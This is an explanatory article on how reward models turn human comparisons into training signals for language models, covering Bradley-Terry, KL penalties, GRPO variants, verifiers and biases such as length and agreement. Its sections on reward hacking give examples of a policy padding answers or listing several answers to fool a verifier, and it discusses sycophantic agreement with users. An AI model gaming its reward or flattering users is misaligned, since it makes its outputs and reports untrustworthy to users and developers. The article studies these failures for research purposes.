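# What reward models must encode: human preferences, several objectives and verifiable rewards

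## How a reward model turns human judgements into a training signal

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for responses that people would probably prefer. Developers use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but continuing a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Developers train the model to follow instructions in a later stage, post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, each response receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses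 more likely.

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. The reference policy is the same model as it was before reinforcement learning began.

People could in principle score the responses themselves, but training produces too many. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained one reasoning model for 10,400 steps, drawing 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step. That comes to about 5.3 million responses, each up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit that later doubled. Reading them at one minute each would take about 89,000 hours. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had already called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for much smaller systems. They asked people about a small sample of the behaviour, fitted a model to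 the answers, and used that model to score everything else.

### From comparisons to a score

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips from Atari games and simulated robots, each clip a second or two long, and asked which was better. Contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. The team asked for comparisons instead of grades because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and they were just as useful for learning what people preferred. Feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions was enough, and about an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had an obvious formula.

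*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the method to summarising Reddit posts. Labellers read a post and picked the better of two summaries; the released dataset holds 64,832 such choices. The reward model was a language model already fine-tuned on summaries, with an added output layer that returns one number. Summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy beat the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human examples.

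Ouyang and colleagues then widened the task to nearly every kind of instruction. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which is efficient because ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then ran on another 31,000 prompts without human labels. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

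All three projects turned choices into scores through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ for the other. The model assumes that

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}.$$

The log-odds that people prefer one response to another equal the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. It predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 4. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

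Fitting the model means finding scores under which the recorded choices look as probable as possible. The loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

If the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If it scores the preferred response 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. In both cases, training pushes the preferred response's score up and the other's down, but the push is about seven times as strong in the second case. The pairs that the model currently gets wrong therefore have the most influence on training.

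The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt would leave all the predictions unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

The formula also allows for disagreement between raters, which is common. Their labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A pair that divides people gets a small gap between its two scores. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one option is far better.

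### From a score to a better policy

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-$n$. The system draws $n$ responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The language model's parameters do not change, but each answer takes $n$ times as much computation to produce.

Best-of-n still shifts the distribution of responses that a user receives, and researchers measure such shifts with the KL divergence. For each response that the new policy produces, take the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy; the KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For best-of-n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula

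$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Four samples give 0.64 nats and a thousand give 5.9. Beyond small values of $n$, each doubling adds only about 0.7.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself and can move it much further. The standard objective therefore sets a price on distance:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

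Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy and $\beta$ the penalty per nat. The reward for a single response becomes $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$. A response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy has a log-ratio of 2.3, so with $\beta$ at 0.05 it loses 0.12 points.

Stiennon and colleagues used this penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer and to keep responses close to those in the reward model's training data, the only region where anyone has checked the scores against human judgements. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) expresses the same idea as a hard limit, maximising the score while the KL divergence stays below a fixed budget.

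An algorithm then uses the scores to update the policy. Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. PPO also trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward a response will earn. A response's advantage is roughly the reward it earns minus this prediction. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

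The value model is often about as large as the policy, which makes it costly in memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to do without it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

GRPO replaces the value model with the group's average reward. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the first response an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero, so the group provides no signal about which response to favour. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations such as the one in *OR Else*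 (2026) add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. GRPO puts the KL penalty directly in the loss instead of subtracting it from each reward. It also discards the absolute level of the score, which is one of several ways that training methods use only part of the information in a reward.

### Four sources of reward

None of these formulas depends on where $r$ comes from. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the same implementation of GRPO serves for a reward model and for an automatic check of the answer. Four sources are in common use, and a single request is enough to show how they differ. A user writes: "A train leaves at 14:35 and arrives at 17:20. How long is the journey? Explain it to a ten-year-old." The policy gives the right answer, 2 hours 45 minutes, with a clear but long-winded explanation. (The scores below are invented for illustration.)

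A scalar reward model gives each answer a single number. Suppose it scores a long answer 1.4 and a curt but correct one 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between these scores predicts that 77% of people would choose the longer answer. The scores don't show whether the longer answer rated higher because of its arithmetic, tone or length.

Other reward models return one score per quality, such as 0.9 for correctness, 0.8 for clarity and 0.3 for concision. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these, including one with an extra layer that adjusts the emphasis on each quality to suit the prompt. The objective above takes only one number, so someone must still choose how to combine the scores. This step is called scalarisation, and its simplest form is a weighted sum.

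A verifier is a program or model that decides whether a response is correct. For the train question, it would extract the final answer, compare it with "2 hours 45 minutes" and return 1 if they match. For a programming task, it might compile the code and run a set of tests. The score doesn't depend on the quality of the explanation, so a correct answer written for a railway engineer would also get 1.

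The fourth source needs a rubric (a list of weighted written criteria for one prompt) and a judge (a language model that grades responses). The rubric here might give 5 points for stating the right duration, 2 for counting up to a whole hour first and 3 for staying under 80 words. If the judge finds that a response meets only the first two criteria, the reward is 7 out of 10. (A judge can also work without a rubric, by picking the better of two responses.) *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) observes that a verifier is formally a special case, a rubric with one criterion of weight 1 that an exact check settles. In practice, though, a judge can be wrong about whether an answer is "clear to a ten-year-old", whereas comparing two durations is mechanical. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that rubrics can supplement a verifier even where a correct answer exists,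 because a right-or-wrong reward carries no information about the reasoning that led to the answer.

Verifiers became central to the field from late 2024. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented post-training recipe, named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), while acknowledging similar earlier work. RLVR keeps the KL-regularised objective but replaces the reward model with a verifier. In Tulu 3, a correct response received a reward of 10 and any other response 0, over roughly 30,000 prompts covering school arithmetic, harder mathematics, and instructions with constraints that a program can check. The gains were modest: accuracy on GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark, rose from 84.3% to 87.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and stayed at 93.5% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

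The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described using rules to score answers wherever possible and a reward model for requests such as creative writing. The developers preferred rules because they are hard to manipulate. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) reported a training run that used only rule-based rewards and no human demonstrations of reasoning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run. This compares the model with its own starting point, so it doesn't measure how much better rule-based rewards work than a reward model. The developers chose rules because they had found learned reward models prone to exploitation in large-scale training, but they returned to reward models for helpfulness and safety, where they had no such rules.

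### Proxy reward and gold reward

The score that training maximises is called the proxy reward, whatever produces it, because it stands in for something else, usually people's considered judgement. To find out how good a stand-in it is, an experimenter needs a stronger standard to take as the truth, called the gold reward.

Human judgement would be the natural gold reward, but collecting it at every stage of training is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller proxy models on 90% of those labels. They could then measure both the gold and proxy scores at any point during optimisation. Aouad and colleagues used the same design in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. This design measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold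 model departs from human judgement.

Over-optimisation is training past the point where the gold reward stops rising, even though the proxy reward continues to rise. Gao and colleagues present it as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues had already observed it with human labellers in 2020. Light optimisation against an early reward model improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

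Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors rather than by doing the task better. For the train question, a policy might list six possible durations so that a poorly designed verifier accepts the response because one is correct, or pad its explanation because the reward model scores longer answers higher. Reward hacking differs from over-optimisation, which describes how the proxy and gold rewards relate during training. A policy can pad its answers while the gold reward is still rising, provided that real improvements outweigh the padding. Many authors, including Aouad and colleagues, nevertheless use the two terms interchangeably.

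The problem remains when a verifier replaces the reward model. In the Tulu 3 RLVR experiments, a lower KL penalty let the policy drift further from its starting point, and its average score across the whole set of benchmarks usually fell.

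## Which properties of a reward the training method uses

A set of scores has an order, gaps of various sizes and an overall level. Each training method uses only some of these properties, so scores that suit one method may not suit another. We start with the KL-regularised objective because it has an exact solution.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt $x$, the objective is the average score minus the price of moving away from the reference policy:

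$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) amounts to moving the score inside the logarithm. Since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the sum equals

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

This would be a KL divergence if the terms in the denominator added up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, turns them into a probability distribution:

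$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The objective is now $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Under the optimal policy, each response's probability is its reference probability times the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. A response that the reference policy never produces keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. Real training only approaches this optimum, because it works from samples and stops early, but the formula shows what the objective favors.

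The ratio between two responses is easier to read, because $Z(x)$ drops out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves this ratio unchanged. *RLVF* (2024), a paper on learning from verbal feedback, sets such a constant to zero for this reason. Multiplying the scores changes the ratio. Doubling them has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a developer can infer little from a value such as $\beta = 0.05$ without knowing the typical gap between scores.

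### One set of scores, three methods

Suppose the reference policy produces three responses with equal probability, and they score 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The table compares these optimal probabilities with the advantages GRPO would compute for the same responses and with the one best-of-n would select.

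| Scores | Optimal probabilities, $\beta = 1$ | GRPO advantages | Best-of-n choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | third |
| 5, 6, 7 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | third |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | third |
| 0, 1, 10 | about 0, 0 and 1 | −0.82, −0.59, 1.41 | third |

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it chooses the same response whether the top one leads by 0.01 or by 8. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly is optimal for best-of-n, regardless of the gaps between their scores.

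GRPO preserves the order and relative spacing of the scores. It removes any shift by subtracting the mean, and removes the scale by dividing by the standard deviation. When the top score rises from 2 to 10, the middle response goes from average to well below average, so GRPO makes it less likely even though its own score has not changed. GRPO does not divide its KL penalty by the standard deviation, so $\beta$ weighs drift against advantages of a standard size, and doubling the scores leaves the update almost unchanged.

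With only two responses in a group, normalisation also removes the spacing between rewards and, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, keeps only the sign of their difference. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an example in *GDPO* in which each response can earn up to two points. Pairs scoring (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all receive advantages of −0.71 and 0.71.

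### What human comparisons can determine

Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only score differences, comparisons cannot reveal a constant that all the responses to a prompt share, and the KL-regularised optimum doesn't need one. *Direct Preference Optimization*, usually shortened to DPO, takes advantage of the match. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

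The last term is hard to compute because it sums over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) notes that it cancels when this expression is substituted into the Bradley-Terry model. Developers can then fit the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. However, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DPO can learn only from preference data, whereas policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO can use any reward.

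Comparisons set the scale of the scores through how often labellers agree. If 65% of labellers prefer one response to another, the gap between their scores is $\log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62$, and if 95% do, it is 2.94. Aouad and colleagues model this by dividing the true difference in quality by a noise constant before applying the formula. With the constant at 1, a true difference of 1 produces 73% agreement. With the constant at 2, labellers respond less to real differences, agreement falls to 62%, and a reward model fitted to their choices would show a gap of 0.5. Two groups of labellers with the same opinions but different levels of care would therefore produce scores on different scales, and the same $\beta$ would hold a policy closer to the reference with one group's scores than with the other's.

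How often labellers agree is a poor measure of how much an error matters. Suppose a response with an obvious spelling mistake loses to a corrected copy 95% of the time, while a medical answer with the wrong dose loses to the right one only 65% of the time because many labellers miss the error. The spelling mistake would then lower the reward nearly five times as much as the wrong dose, and the comparisons would contain no information about the harm the wrong dose could do.

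The value of $\beta$ determines how much more often the policy produces the response that most labellers preferred. Suppose 65% of labellers preferred one of two responses, and both were equally likely at the start. If $\beta$ is 1, the optimal policy produces the two responses in a ratio of exactly 65 to 35. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the ratio is about 240,000 to 1, and the response that 35% of labellers preferred practically disappears.

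Some uses of a score also need a meaningful zero. A developer might want a chatbot to decline whenever its best response scores below 0, or to find the prompts that the policy handles worst. Comparisons within a prompt can't support either use, because they leave each prompt's overall level open. Ouyang and colleagues' method of centring the scores on human demonstrations doesn't solve this, since it shifts every prompt by the same amount. A reward model does give each prompt some particular level, because it uses the same parameters for all of them, but no comparison in its training data has tested that level. (Tracking the average score over a fixed set of prompts is safe, since each prompt's constant is the same before and after training.)

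Conditional rewards also depend on whether a score means the same thing on every prompt. Liu and colleagues describe designs that reward an easier quality, such as staying under a length limit, only when the score for a harder one reaches a threshold. A verifier's score of 1 means correct on every prompt, but the same threshold on a Bradley-Terry reward model's score could be strict on one prompt and lax on another.

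### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards, which is a problem when the responses are nearly equal. Suppose four responses to one prompt score 0, 0, 0 and 1, and four responses to another score 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. In both groups, the best response gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, so GRPO trains equally hard on both. But on the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of people would choose the better response, while a gap of 0.01 predicts only 50.25%.

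Errors in the score also do the most damage when the gaps between scores are small. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each score as true quality plus random noise. If true quality varies within a group with a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, noise makes up about 0.2% of the variance. If the standard deviation of true quality is only 0.01, the same noise makes up 96%. Normalisation then scales both groups to the same variance, so in the second group the policy learns almost entirely from the reward model's errors.

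Li and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a learned reward model, with and without the division. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative-writing prompts, though the error margins for creative writing just overlap. In mathematics, where the reward was an exact 0 or 1, the division made little difference.

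*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example of this amplification in a recommender system, where one of the rewards is the share of people who named the recommended item. If only one list in a group scores, normalising within the group gives it the same advantage whether one person in 40 named the item or all 40 did. One training run with this reward diverged, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. The paper treats this as a worst case. With a control on length, a different model trained on the same reward without trouble, and normalising within each group helped at that model's size.

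The division can distort even a noise-free reward. Forecasters often receive a proper score, such as the Brier score (the negative of the squared error), which is highest on average when they report the true probability. If an event happens 70% of the time and the two forecasts are 65% and 75%, the higher forecast scores 0.06 better when the event happens and 0.14 worse when it doesn't. Since $0.7 \times 0.06 = 0.3 \times 0.14$, these differences cancel on average, and the average forecast stays at 70%. The division makes the two differences the same size, and because the higher forecast scores better 70% of the time, training then pushes the forecasts towards certainty.

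*AlphaBet* (2026) reports this kind of overconfidence in a language model trained to forecast events. With normalisation, the model's probabilities became too extreme and its proper scores steadily worsened. The accuracy of its top choice stayed about the same, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

These results support subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. This is almost the same as an older method, RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average for the others in its group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the two differ only by a constant factor, which adjusting the learning rate can offset. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 was also trained without the division.

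The drawback of dropping the division by the standard deviation is that hard problems get less weight. If $k$ of $G$ responses are correct and rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's update is $\sigma$ times the contrast between correct and incorrect responses, while Dr. GRPO's is $\sigma^2$ times that contrast. With one correct response in eight, the multiplier is 66% of its value for an even split under GRPO, but only 44% under Dr. GRPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that the lower weight may matter if the rare success is the one worth learning from. Whether to divide therefore depends on whether a small spread of rewards usually comes from a hard problem with an exact check or from similar responses with noisy scores.

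### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response earns the same reward, and such groups are common with verifiers. Bay and Yearick use solve rates from a set of 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight responses would be all correct or all wrong. Learned reward models rarely produce exact ties, but Razin and colleagues show that near-ties also slow training.

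Reward variance measures the spread of a reward model's scores over the current policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses drawn at random. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of response pairs that it ranks in the same order as the gold reward. Since accuracy ignores the size of the gaps, two reward models can have the same accuracy but very different reward variances. For example, scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 rank three responses in the same order as scores of 0, 1 and 2, but with one ten-thousandth of the variance.

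Let $V$ be the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time $t$ needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount satisfies

$$t \;\geq\; C \cdot V^{-1/3},$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum length of a response and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. Dividing the variance by 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as to the proxy.

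If the likely responses all score about the same, their unnormalised advantages are close to zero and the policy barely moves. The proof also shows that the gradient cannot grow quickly, because its rate of change shrinks along with it. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training.

Razin and colleagues construct two extreme reward models for a simplified policy that has a separate parameter for every response. The first ranks every pair of responses correctly but gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to produce, so improvement can take arbitrarily long. The second ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one good response far above the rest, and the policy soon learns to produce that response, provided it wasn't too rare at the start.

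To test this in practice, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with RLOO, using an existing reward model as the gold reward. They fitted five proxies to the gold reward's preferences, varying how much of the training data came from the policy's own responses. They made a sixth proxy from the gold reward by keeping its ranking of responses but shrinking the differences between their rewards. On a common scale, the reward variance of the first five ranged from 0.31 to 0.63, compared with 0.11 for the sixth.

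The squeezed version was 100% accurate, but it raised the gold reward more slowly than proxies that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation comes from only a few reward models, one of which the team designed to be accurate and slow, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

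For the first couple of passes, training on one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26. With continued training on a proxy, however, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall. High variance makes the reward rise faster, but an inaccurate proxy still trains the policy toward the wrong behavior.

Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may clearly separate one language model's responses but give nearly equal scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues paired four public reward models with several language models, the best reward model differed from one language model to the next. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in proxy reward with every language model, but it was inaccurate, and the gold reward didn't rise to match. A single benchmark accuracy figure doesn't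 measure variance or its dependence on the policy.

Rescaling the scores didn't change the pattern in the team's preliminary experiments. Multiplying them all by 10 raises the variance a hundredfold, but it also multiplies the noise in the estimated gradient by 10. GRPO's division does the same kind of rescaling automatically. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language-model agents, derives a lower bound on the error in GRPO's gradient estimate for a given prompt. If the noise in the rewards is fixed, halving the reward variance doubles that bound. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) notes that Razin and colleagues also found slower training at low variance under GRPO, and proposes adjusting the rewards to increase their variance.

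The table below summarizes these requirements. Spacing is the relative size of the gaps between rewards for responses to the same prompt, and scale is the absolute size of those gaps. Zero is a reward level that means the same thing on every prompt. Spread is a clear difference in reward among the responses the policy produces.

| Use of the score | Order | Spacing | Scale | Zero | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
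| Best-of-n | Yes | No | No | No | Only enough to avoid ties |
| KL-regularised optimum | Yes | Yes | Yes, relative to $\beta$ | No | Yes, or the optimum stays near the reference |
| RLOO and Dr. GRPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| GRPO | Yes | Yes, in groups of three or more | No | No | Yes, and larger than the noise |
| Threshold on the score | Yes | No | Yes, unless the threshold is zero | Yes | No |
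| Comparing levels across prompts | Yes | No | Yes, the same on every prompt | Yes | No |

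## What a reward model learns from human comparisons

A reward model can produce scores with ample spread and a suitable scale and still rank the wrong response first. It may have learned a feature that usually accompanies quality, such as length, instead of quality. The labellers may have picked the worse response by mistake, or they may want different things, so that no single score fits them all.

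### Features that go along with quality

Suppose labellers always choose the more informative of two answers, and the more informative answer is also the longer one in 65% of pairs. A reward model that can measure length but not informativeness does best by scoring the longer answer 0.62 higher, the log-odds of 65%. This lowers its average loss from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.65. A model that could identify the more informative answer would do better, but this is harder to learn, and length still helps wherever the model can't do it reliably. Only the 35% of pairs in which the shorter answer wins count against relying on length. During reinforcement learning, the policy can then raise its score by padding its answers.

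*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls traits such as length and a deferential tone "survivor features", because they survive when a rich judgement is reduced to one number. Policies drift towards these traits because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

Length is the best-known case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of preference data: human judgements of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD). The average response grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To measure how much of the rise in reward came from length, they grouped responses into 20-token bins and compared scores before and after training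 within each bin. Improvement within bins made up 53% of the gain on Stack, 27% on RLCD and only 2% on WebGPT, and the rest came from responses getting longer.

The team then dropped the reward model and rewarded only closeness to a target length. In comparisons judged by language models instead of humans, the resulting policies beat the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Any bias the simulated judges have towards long answers can't fully explain these results. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer answers than the length-trained policy did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by making them more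 descriptive.

They traced most of the bias to the reward models. On WebGPT, reward scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length, although the preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so the model had been relying mostly on length. Another intervention cut the correlation to 0.35 and kept accuracy at 62.5%, so the correlation can be reduced to some extent without losing accuracy. The models and datasets were small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of how much a reward model built today depends on length.

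### Agreement, tone and apologies

Agreeing with the user is a harder case than length, because it is often the right thing to do. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user who needed correcting, and OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because of it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) used logistic regression to find which features of a response predicted people's choices in hh-rlhf, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. With the other features held fixed, matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. People were also more likely to choose truthful responses.

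That result could mean that people reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) tested this by separating agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. A language model graded responses from three datasets on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge to explicit validation of the user's claim. Its judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of human experts about 92% of the time. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more, equally or less agreeable than the other, and the gap between "more" and "less". The last column gives the same gap for invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, where agreement is most misleading.

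| Dataset | More | Equal | Less | Gap | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of an open website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Ties are the most common outcome everywhere, and much of the preference for agreement is for agreement with valid claims. But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is large. Visitors to that site vote on answers to their own questions, which may be why they prefer answers that agree with them, though the datasets differ in other ways too. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was about twice as wide on high-stakes claims as on low-stakes ones (16.3 points against 7.8), whereas in HH-RLHF it was narrower on high-stakes claims (2.9 points against 12.5).

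This is compatible with the 2023 finding, because a feature can be one of the best predictors of a noisy choice and still decide few choices. The data can still cause problems even though the average gap is small. When the two responses in HH-RLHF differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. A reward model with no other information would score that response 0.35 higher, and training magnifies such small differences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that when a dataset is full of valid claims, it can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the reward model to reward agreement itself. As with length, the data contain too few cases where the feature appears without the quality, or the quality without the feature.

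*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small open reward model before and after it was trained on the 160,800 pairs in hh-rlhf. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature changed the reward score. Before training, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a comparable harmful one. After training, it scored 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. Training on the comparisons therefore mostly moved scores in the intended direction, though eloquence still raised them. Rewriting responses in a more positive tone made the reward model more likely to disagree with the human choices.

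Even after training, this reward model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. The labels account for some of these disagreements. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked as people had both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with people both times. Revel and colleagues conclude that many of these pairs are ambiguous, and a reward model that matched the human label on all of them would not obviously be better.

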